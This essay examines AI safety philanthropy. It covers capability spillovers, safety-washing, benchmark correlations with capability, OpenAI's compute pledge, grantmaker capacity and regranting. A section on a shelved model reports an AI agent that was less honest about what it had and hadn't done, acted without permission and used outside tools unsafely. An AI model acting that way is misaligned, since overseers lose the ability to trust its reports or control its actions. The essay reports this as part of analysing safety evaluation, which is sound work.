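In April 2025 Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a start-up aiming for "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on frontier capabilities.

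Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to leading AI labs. In these, a model might add a feature to a program or find a bug, and its grade is used as the reward signal in training. The company raised $9.1 million in 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. That August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing paying around $1.5 billion to license the technology and hire some of the staff. The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网, 2026) reported that by September Google had completed the deal, and Besiroglu and more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved to Google DeepMind.

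The $1.5 billion under discussion was about 8,000 times the size of the Epoch grant. If both are treated as ordinary capabilities spending, the grant would have sped up AI by about 30 seconds and the $1.5 billion by nearly three days. But the amount Google was prepared to pay reflects the value of the technology and staff to Google, which may be very different from their effect on AI progress as a whole. The grant was also only one of several sources of support for Epoch, and the founders might have started a similar company without working there.

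Some people accused Mechanize's founders of using research that safety donors had paid for, but the forum discussions produced no clear evidence of this. One accuser admitted not knowing which results Mechanize was using. Another person said the founders had basically built Mechanize while at Epoch, citing a tweet that claimed they had done closely related work there, but then conceded that it was a little too strong to say they had definitely done so.

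Others thought that the critics had misunderstood Epoch from the start. Its staff had long held varied views on AI risk, and Barnett had been open about his scepticism. Epoch's director wrote that he had co-founded it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He pointed out that people who disagreed with him, including those who wrote well-known warnings about very fast AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work.

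That defence makes betrayal less likely, but while funders got the forecasts of AI progress they wanted, they also helped to support people who then used their expertise to speed that progress up. One commenter argued that funders should look at everything an organisation does, as well as the project in the proposal. Another noted that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, long enough for its views to change before it had spent the money. If an organisation's views do change, the commenter suggested, it might owe donors a refund or pass unspent money on to other groups.

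### How grantmakers screen for spillovers

The LTFF manager described how the fund handles the risk, stressing that these were personal views. The fund's technically qualified members judge most alignment grants, and the manager flags possible harms in grants of all kinds. The manager found colleagues sensible about such warnings and thought the fund was probably better at handling the risk than most comparable funders. But the manager thought someone with good judgement who cared only about avoiding spillovers would do better, because the fund was also trying to find grants that did a lot of good.

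The fund's members were, on average, more optimistic than many LessWrong users about alignment research that works with today's methods. The manager thought this kind of research was more likely than other kinds to speed up AI. The fund also hadn't kept good track of harm from past grants, so it could not tell whether its screening worked. It could not list its ten worst grants, for example, though it was working on this.

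The manager doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60 or 70% chance of turning out well, and compared grants to flips of a slightly favourable coin. If a fund makes 100 equally important grants, each with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing as much harm, it has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm overall. That chance falls back to about 60% if one grant matters more than all the others together, or if all the grants depend on the same view of AI, which could be mistaken.

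One proposed rule is to leave companies to do the research their own products need, and to fund work on the problems that will remain. Under this rule, safety researchers would have left basic RLHF to capabilities teams and studied how a model might learn to please its raters instead of doing what they wanted. Christiano's experience is the best argument against the rule, since he thought researchers had to build the basic method before they could make real progress on its flaws. The rule is easier to apply to theoretical work on systems far stronger than today's, because companies have little reason to fund that work.

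### Past harm and the next dollar

Even if safety spending has done net harm so far, the next grant may still do good, and withholding it would not undo past effects such as the founding of OpenAI. Suppose the field's work to date lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brought powerful AI forward by two years, mostly by helping to found companies. If each year of lost time adds 1 percentage point of risk, the field has raised the risk by 1 point overall. The next $100 million could still lower the risk by 0.05 points while bringing powerful AI forward by 26 minutes.

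The next dollar of safety funding is also much less likely to be the reason a new AI company exists. DeepMind's founders needed an introduction to their first investor. By contrast, The Next Web describes Mirendil, a start-up that aims to sell AI systems that speed up AI research, as one of many companies drawing on a flood of capital. Its team of about 20 comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. When investors compete to fund such people, a safety donor would have to do something unusual to affect whether they start a company.

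But losing time may now do more harm. Christiano argued that speeding things up by a week did little damage in 2018 because so little work on reducing the risk was done each week. The field now commits hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so that is no longer true. If a year's delay is now worth 5 points, the example programme breaks even at a speedup of less than four days. That is still about 200 times as long as 26 minutes, so an ordinary grant passes easily, but a grant with even a 1% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by a year does not.

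Very large sums could do harm without any such breakthrough if donors chose badly. The alignment researcher who objected to $100 billion a year of public money predicted that more than 90% of the field would end up doing alignment in name only. If $90 billion of that money had the same effect as ordinary capabilities spending, each year of funding would bring powerful AI forward by up to 163 days, and the programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.45 points to break even. If only 10% of the money had this effect, the break-even reduction would be 0.05 points. The actual acceleration would probably be smaller in both cases, since a sudden increase in spending of nearly half would face the same shortages of skilled people that limit safety research.

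## Work that only looks like safety

A project that is about alignment in name only uses up money meant for safety, though it may do little to speed up AI. Critics call this safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and use the word for three things: researchers publishing ordinary capabilities work as safety work, applicants rewording existing plans to fit a funder's call, and companies using safety research or grants to improve their reputations. Most of this only wastes money, but it does harm when someone with influence over AI relies on it.

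People disagree about whether "safety-washing" implies bad faith. In a LessWrong exchange about Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers, a defender of the programme was untroubled that about one project in six ended up being mainly about something other than safety, and that another one in six was useful for both safety and capabilities. The defender said that safety-washing requires intent and that the mentors cared about safety. A critic replied that most greenwashing isn't consciously planned either, because people find ways to justify what pays.

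Honest people also mean different things by safety. A researcher who thinks human extinction is far-fetched and works on making chatbots less sexist can fairly call that AI safety. Researchers' motives are therefore a poor guide for donors, who mostly need to know whether the work reduces a danger that would otherwise have remained.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and gave each model a single capabilities score, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of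 the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the chat models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
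| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
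| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general ability. A company could raise its score on those just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

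The way a test is scored can create the link. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also counts errors in the answers themselves. If one model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time, both have confidence that matches their accuracy exactly. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates errors in confidence had a correlation of only 0.20.

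More money can encourage this kind of work if funders reward higher scores on such benchmarks, because the easiest way to raise those scores is often to make the whole model better. Ren and colleagues also complain of "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety work because a safety team wrote it. As donors pay for more such teams, people accept more papers as safety work without asking what danger they reduce.

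### What a high correlation leaves open

A property can correlate with capability and still matter for safety. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that such problems will shrink as companies build better models, so safety researchers should work on the ones that will remain. A high correlation is therefore mainly a reason to expect a grant to add little to what companies would do anyway.

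Even that can be wrong, because a correlation between rankings ignores the size of the differences. If three models, from weakest to strongest, avoid 50%, 51% and 52% of a set of dangerous errors, the correlation is 1, even though scaling up has barely reduced the errors. A reader raised a related point in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by the team behind the paper, and a team member agreed that they could have been more explicit about how much scores vary between models.

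Another reader pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so safety research could explain some of the correlation. If so, it would be a mistake to cut that research because companies seem to make progress without it. The same team member accepted that the correlations don't establish cause and might not hold for later models, but called them "a practical starting point" for deciding which problems will persist.

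Donors can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a controlled comparison, in which researchers test a model before and after applying a safety technique. Even the Brier score may work well for that. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last, because researchers in one area had proposed measures that controlled for capability and later work gradually stopped using them. But a funder can require the comparison in a grant, which is easier than changing the habits of a whole field.

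### The same question in 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlations were negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

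The BBQ benchmark shows how this can mislead people outside the field. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet Desai and colleagues found that it was often the only bias result companies reported when they released a model.

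Other recent work gives reasons not to rely too heavily on any one correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, a test in which models read records of what AI agents did and decide whether the behaviour was unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, down from 0.85 when the sample had nine models. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is enough to take a correlation of 0.8 seriously. But two unrelated rankings of 26 models would show a correlation of at least 0.2 in either direction about a third of the time, so the weak correlations in their table could easily be noise.

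The direction can also change. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models on a scale where a higher score means more sycophancy. In generation 2.5 the Pro model was worse, at 1.94 against 1.71, but in generation 3.0 the Pro models were slightly better, at 1.46 against 1.53. *Safetywashing* had suggested that such a change was possible, since truthfulness had also become more closely linked to capability as models improved. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds that some safety properties improve with scale, some get worse and many are flat or mixed. The 2024 table therefore describes the models of its time, and a donor using the method today would have to repeat the measurements.

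### Rewording a plan to fit the call

Researchers can easily describe their existing work as safety work. A LessWrong commenter who had spent two years building a forecasting platform for AI questions argued that almost any AI paper can be said to help with existential risk in some scenario, if the description is abstract enough. The commenter had left the platform because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment.

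Bigger grants make applying more worthwhile. If an application takes two weeks and has a 5% chance of success, applying for a $50,000 grant is worth $2,500 in expectation, and applying for a $1 million grant is worth $50,000. Many researchers with no interest in safety would ignore the first grant and apply for the second.

The design of a call for proposals also affects how easily applicants can reword existing work as safety research. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company deliberately left its list of topics open and invited applications from anyone whose safety project could go faster with more credits. An open list makes sense if a funder wants ideas it hasn't thought of, but work already under way can also qualify. A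 narrow call has a different weakness, because applicants can see exactly which words to use in their proposals.

There is little direct evidence that many applicants do this. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one of three causes of safety-washing but don't count any cases, and the 2022 warnings about people gaming applications were mostly hearsay. Some grantmakers do seem to look for signs that are harder to fake. For example, Coefficient Giving's grantmaker saw that the recipients of its mathematical safety grants knew the field's literature.

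Suppose a fund receives 100 genuine safety proposals and 20 proposals for other work, reworded to sound like safety. It accepts half of the genuine proposals and a tenth of the reworded ones, so it makes 52 grants, two of them for reworded work. The fund then grows and becomes well known, and it receives 160 genuine proposals and 400 reworded ones. If its reviewers are as accurate as before, it makes 120 grants, and a third of them go to reworded work. At $250,000 a grant, the extra $17 million has paid for 30 more genuine projects, at about $567,000 each. That is more than twice what the fund spent per genuine project when it was small, but it now supports 80 genuine projects instead of 50.

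Rewording a proposal as safety work sometimes changes the research too. If a team studying reliability adds an experiment on deception to win a grant, and runs it properly, the funder gets some safety research for its money.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. An investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. By May 2024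 both team leaders had announced their departures, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

The wording gave OpenAI a lot of leeway over how much computing power to provide and when. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, it could keep the promise with 20 units, or 2% of the 2027 total. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company and was still upholding it. One critic of that reply thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise, but conceded that the literal wording might not require it to deliver anything until 2027.

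A pledge like this earns goodwill as soon as it is announced, but the company has to fulfill it later, and outsiders can't check whether it does. Still, the team did real research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. When Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Outsiders would have learned much less about OpenAI's priorities if the team had never existed.

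More money for the safety field could indirectly make such promises more common. If donors pay to train hundreds of people who want to work on safety, a company that looks careful will find it easier to hire them.

### Companies that pay outside researchers

The Thinking Machines credits can only be spent on Tinker, the company's service for further training models. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and researchers who spend them learn to use its product. But the suggested topics include whether attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the company says negative results would be useful. It had recently released two open-weight models of its own, so good research on this topic could embarrass it.

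Anthropic's fellowship benefits the company more directly. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% have published work from the programme. In a later job advert, Anthropic reported that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers. The advert also mentions fellows on capabilities-focused projects. They applied through the same portal as the safety fellows, although Anthropic was working to separate the two.

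An applicant drawn in by the programme's reputation for safety could end up making models more capable, and a donor who counted every fellow as a safety researcher would overestimate the field's growth. But Anthropic discloses the arrangement and pays for it, and at least some of the publications are plainly safety research. Calling the whole programme safety-washing would ignore most of its work.

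### GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety tests can also stop a company from releasing a product. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

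The tests therefore measured something other than capability, and OpenAI could not have passed them just by building a stronger model. That makes them worth having by the standard of *Safetywashing*.

A sceptic can point out that customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The decision also brought favourable publicity. The sacrifice was limited because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Even so, the company gave up a more capable model that was days or weeks from release. The Journal called this a rare case, so it is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, but not that they usually would.

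### When a wasted grant becomes a harmful one

If a donor pays $1 million for a paper that a company would have written anyway, and nobody changes a decision because of it, the donor loses $1 million. Even if the full amount speeds up AI as much as ordinary capabilities spending does, the earlier estimate for capability spillovers implies that powerful AI would arrive less than three minutes sooner.

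Work that only looks like safety does serious harm only if somebody acts on the false impression it creates. Suppose a law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and has a 50% chance of passing. An empty safety programme persuades a few legislators that companies are already managing the risk, and the chance drops to 48%. The programme has added 0.01 percentage points of risk, a fifth of the direct benefit of the $100 million programme in the previous section's example. If the chance of passing fell to 40%, the added risk would cancel that benefit. Nobody has measured how much companies' safety claims affect legislation, so the example shows only how large the effect would need to be.

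Misleading test results can do the same kind of damage. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets a headline score of 0.69 on R-Judge, because about 53% of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. A developer who chose a monitor by this score alone could pick a useless one.

Accurate scores can also give false assurance if the test covers the wrong situation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model. Such a test would probably miss a model that oversteps its instructions halfway through a long task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A company could publish excellent and accurate results on most of these benchmarks for a model that would be reckless to release.

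### How much of this depends on donors

Donors have the most control over grant applications reworded to sound like safety work, which exist only because somebody is offering grants. They have some control over capabilities research labeled as safety, since they can refuse to reward benchmark scores that rise as models scale up. But universities and companies would produce plenty of that research without donors.

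Philanthropy has much less influence on how companies manage their reputations. OpenAI's computing pledge and the Thinking Machines credits used the companies' own resources, so a smaller Open Philanthropy budget would not have prevented either. A donor can still make a company look safer by endorsing it, which was Hoffman's complaint about the 2017 grant to OpenAI. That harm depends on which companies the donor supports, not on the size of its budget.

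Some of the money also pays for research that exposes the problem. Angelina Wang, who co-wrote the study that questioned BBQ, acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A co-author acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so company funding doesn't always lead to flattering results.

Donors will be harder to separate from companies if the expected wealth arrives, because so much of it consists of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that depends on the OpenAI Foundation for most of its income has a reason to go easy on OpenAI, even if nobody at the foundation asks it to. If it had several funders with no stake in the company, it could publish a damaging result and still pay its staff.

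## How many grants the grantmakers can judge

Somebody has to tell useful safety work from imitations before a donor pays for it, and few people do this for a living. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If it is right, $1 billion a year in grants is $17 million to $33 million per person.

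When a grantmaker's budget grows faster than its staff, either some money sits unspent or each grant gets less scrutiny. Unspent money does neither good nor harm, while rushed grants can do harm. But a reviewer who rushes through three times as many proposals may still achieve more than a careful one.

### From application to renewal

Applying for a grant can be quick. In 2026, Astralis Foundation put out *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for about $10 million of projects on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The foundation expected the first form to take under an hour and aimed to reach a final decision within eight weeks. Most of the work in between falls to the grantmaker, who reads the proposal, checks the applicants' record, talks to people who know the subject, and tries to work out what the money would change.

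The grantmaker often also reshapes the project. According to Hazell, that can mean asking for a bigger budget for one part and a smaller one for another, or making the second half of the money depend on milestones. The grantmaker then writes up the case for senior staff, who approve the grant but have little time to investigate it themselves. After legal checks and payment, the grantmaker advises the grantee and eventually considers whether to renew the grant. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on work other than making grants, such as writing strategy memos and hiring.

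Funders save time by rejecting most applications early. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 for full proposals and funded 60. If a first look takes 20 minutes and a full review takes ten hours, screening 800 applications takes about 270 hours and reviewing the 101 takes about 1,000. A funder without that much time has to turn down projects it might have liked. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme, which isn't confined to AI, funded 42 of 654 applicants and rejected some with great ideas partly because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

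Renewals can be much quicker, because the funder already knows the organisation. They take longer when the grantmaker wants the grantee to expand into a new area or needs to help it make an important hire.

Active grantmaking takes the most time. Staff have to study a field, outline an organisation it lacks, and persuade someone capable to leave their job to run that organisation before there is anything to review. Coefficient Giving's 2026 wish list included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialist auditors, and technology for checking whether parties to an AI agreement are keeping to it.

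The money a grantmaker moves is a poor measure of what these tasks achieve. Suppose renewing a $5 million grant takes 40 hours and creating an organisation with a $2 million budget takes 400. The grantmaker moves $125,000 an hour on the renewal and only $5,000 an hour on the new organisation. But suppose also that the renewal would have gone ahead anyway, and the grantmaker's work makes it 2% better. That work is worth $100,000, or $2,500 an hour. If the new organisation would not otherwise exist and does twice as much good per dollar as a grant at the funding bar, creating it adds $2 million more value than spending the same budget at the bar, or $5,000 an hour.

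### Money that waits for staff

Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hired one fewer person, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". It routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to in each round, and it had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed a call for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, although Muehlhauser would have liked to do both.

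Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important, but he also knew what was in the queue. Hazell, who no longer had jobs to fill there, remembered proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund but waited too long or were rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

Leaving $30 million in an account for a year wastes only part of its value. If a dollar next year does as much good as 80 cents now, the loss is equivalent to $6 million. If the shortage persists and the same money stays unspent, the loss would grow to about $20 million after five years.

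Idle money is evidence that extra funding in past years would have bought little, but not that it would have done harm. The funder also had some control over the limit. Favaloro said the shortage of grantmaking capacity in technical safety came partly from trouble hiring technical grantmakers. Good Ventures could not have fixed that just by offering more money for grants, but its advisers could have recruited earlier, paid more or accepted less experienced people.

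Some readers doubted that the shortage of candidates was real. One who had been through such hiring rounds complained that organisations keep urging people to apply and then reject almost all of them. The reader thought it very unlikely that a job attracted fewer than ten qualified people, and blamed status-seeking for the unfilled jobs. Hazell answered in the same discussion that many bright and well-meaning applicants lack other traits the work requires. His post mentions spotting neglected problems, judging whether a team can carry out its plan, and being comfortable with breadth instead of depth.

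### Five organisations that could use $10 million

A commenter whom Muehlhauser addressed as Scott, and who had sometimes been an SFF recommender, was puzzled by the account of idle money. Scott could immediately name five organisations, Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, and thought each could use another $10 million and probably do good with it by Coefficient Giving's own standards. Scott offered these names as a proof of concept, not a considered list. The extra $50 million would be about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

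Scott then pointed to SFF, which takes on people who know the community but may not have years of AI safety experience, gives them a month or two, and lets them grant millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if the job is too hard for such people, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can perform well, have a use for more money and still have a funding gap for any of four reasons:

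- It wants a more varied set of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- The extra money would do good, but less than the funding bar requires.
- It found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and staff cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is already in the queue for renewal or expansion, but nobody will have time for it soon.

Hiring grantmakers would help with the last two but not the first two. More staff at Coefficient Giving can't make a grantee less dependent on Coefficient Giving, and a group below the bar stays below it however many people evaluate it. A list of organisations with funding gaps therefore doesn't show whether grantmakers are the bottleneck. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

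Muehlhauser also said he knew unfavourable things about some of SFF's grantees and wondered whether recommenders would have chosen differently with more time. A reader suggested telling SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant.

Muehlhauser answered the dilemma itself by saying that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas he expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations. Someone with a month to spare can reasonably decide that METR should have more money, since other funders have already examined it and its work is public, but would struggle to recruit the founder of an auditing firm that doesn't exist yet.

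Scott had also heard that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. That would explain the shortage, but it would make a general appeal for applicants misleading. Muehlhauser said generalist jobs often suited people straight out of university, and four such recruits on his team had each moved a lot of money within 18 months. But he could hire only a limited number before he needed more experienced people to manage them.

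### Twenty-eight people for each grantmaker

Another reader disputed the shortage of grantmakers. If AI safety has about 1,400 full-time staff and 50 full-time grantmakers, each grantmaker is responsible for about 28 people, or about three organisations if the average one has perhaps ten staff. The load would be even lower because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that need no grants. The reader expected a grantmaker to handle more than three organisations, especially since many grants are renewals.

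A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that the ratio measured the wrong thing. Much of the work is drawing new people into the field, so the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if funded.

The reader was not convinced, because at one grantmaker per researcher everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do research instead, so the ratio must matter at some level. The reader also thought that a surplus of money might be a reason for grantmakers to start projects themselves. If a new grantmaker would otherwise have led a good research group, the field does lose someone worth funding in exchange for someone to approve grants.

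Neither side knew how many good projects were missing because of a lack of grantmakers. But the ratio suggests that the people who approve renewals could manage a larger field, and that the shortage is mostly in creating new organisations.

### Careful and hurried review

Suppose a fund receives 100 applications, of which 20 are good and 80 are bad. A good grant adds 3 units of value and a bad one subtracts 1, because the money could have funded something better or because the project does damage. A careful reviewer funds 80% of the good applications and 10% of the bad ones, and so makes 16 good grants and 8 bad ones. The total value is 48 − 8, or 40 units.

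Applications then triple while the staff stays the same. If the reviewer rushes through all 300 and funds 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad, the fund makes 36 good grants and 48 bad. More than half of its grants are now mistakes, and an outsider could easily make an embarrassing list of them. Yet the good grants add 108 units of value and the bad ones subtract 48, leaving a total of 60, which is 50% more than before.

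The result reverses if the new applicants are worse. Easy money can attract people who reword old plans or pretend to care about the cause. If only 10% of the 300 are good, the hurried reviewer makes 18 good grants and 54 bad ones, for a total value of zero. At 5%, the total is −30.

The fund could instead review 100 applications carefully and ignore the rest, or take a hurried look at as many as it has time for and give a careful second review to those that pass. The table compares all three methods at equal staff time, assuming that a careful review takes three times as long as a hurried one.

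| Method | Value if 20% of applications are good | Value if 10% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of 100, the rest unread | 40 | 15 |
| Hurried review of all 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Hurried look, then careful review of those that pass | 44 | 22 |

Hurried review is better than careful review if more than about one application in seven is good. Two-stage review works best when few applications are good. It does much worse than hurried review when 20% are good, because the second reviews take up so much time that only a little over half of the 300 applications get a first look. The table also makes two-stage review look better than it is by assuming that the two reviews make unrelated mistakes. A reader who mistakes a bad proposal for a good one after half an hour may make the same mistake after a day.

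More reviewers would help more than any of these methods. With three times as many, the fund could judge all 300 applications carefully and achieve 120 units if 20% of them were good, or 45 if 10% were.

### How far to trust a reviewer

The example's careful reviewer may be better than any real one. The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process and had 43 reviewers rate applications from the same set of 25. The reviewers did not agree about which were better, and an application's rating seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on its content.

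That test was hard because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, and reviewers who can't rank good proposals might still agree about terrible ones. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicant's record. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and found that the scores did little to distinguish among the top 20%. Reviewers seem able to reject weak proposals but not to pick the best of the strong ones.

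Several reviewers can estimate expert opinion better than one. If a single reviewer's score has a correlation of 0.45 with the average view of all qualified reviewers, the average score from four independent reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.71. But this takes four times the work, and expert opinion may itself be wrong about what makes AI safer.

One critic, who spent five years refereeing grant rounds for homelessness services, wants AI safety funders to publish scoring rules that include the points for each criterion. Applicants would then know what to aim for, and staff would find it harder to favour work they like. The rules would not guarantee consistent scores, since the reviewers in the NIH experiment all had the same instructions and still disagreed. They would also make it easier for applicants to reword an old plan to fit.

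### Twenty funders and one bad project

Muehlhauser expected dozens of philanthropists to enter the field with tens of billions of dollars. That would add people to judge grants, but it would also create a danger that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the group acts. Even if everyone means well, errors in judgment will then lead to harmful actions more often than if the group decided together.

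Suppose a project would do harm and each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly backing it. A single funder would reject it 95% of the time. With 20 independent funders, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the project has a 64% chance of being funded.

The same arithmetic helps good projects that most funders misjudge. The table adds a valuable but unusual project that each funder has only a 20% chance of backing, and shows the results when a project needs more than one supporter.

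| Funders who must agree, out of 20 | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the odd but good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 99% |
| Two | 26% | 93% |
| Three | 8% | 79% |

Asking for a second supporter would prevent more than half of the harmful grants and lose few of the good ones. Real funders talk to each other and read the same forums, so their errors overlap. That makes it less likely that at least one of them backs a harmful project, and more likely that they all miss an unusual good one.

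The curse applies only where a single grant can do real damage, for example by helping to start a company that speeds up AI or by turning a political party against regulation. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position first talk to the others who could act, or give weight to what the group as a whole would decide. A funder could, for example, ask other funders why they declined such a grant before making it.

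### Lending the chequebook to part-timers

Regranting uses the judgement of people already in the field. A donor gives a budget to a researcher or other well-informed person, who makes grants alongside an ordinary job. Manifund, a nonprofit that has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because these people know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed.

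It has made some very small early-stage grants. In October 2023 one regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, so that Long didn't have to spend that time applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. Another grant gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools DeepMind and Anthropic now use.

Manifund's boldest claim is about Timaeus, a research group to which four regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, and the combined group received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the early grants like shares in a start-up and values them at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has regranted in total. That valuation measures how much another funder was willing to pay, not how much safer AI has become. Timaeus might also have found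 the $143,000 elsewhere, and Manifund chose its examples by looking for successes. Still, the grants show that part-time grantmakers can find an organisation years before the largest funder gives it a large grant.

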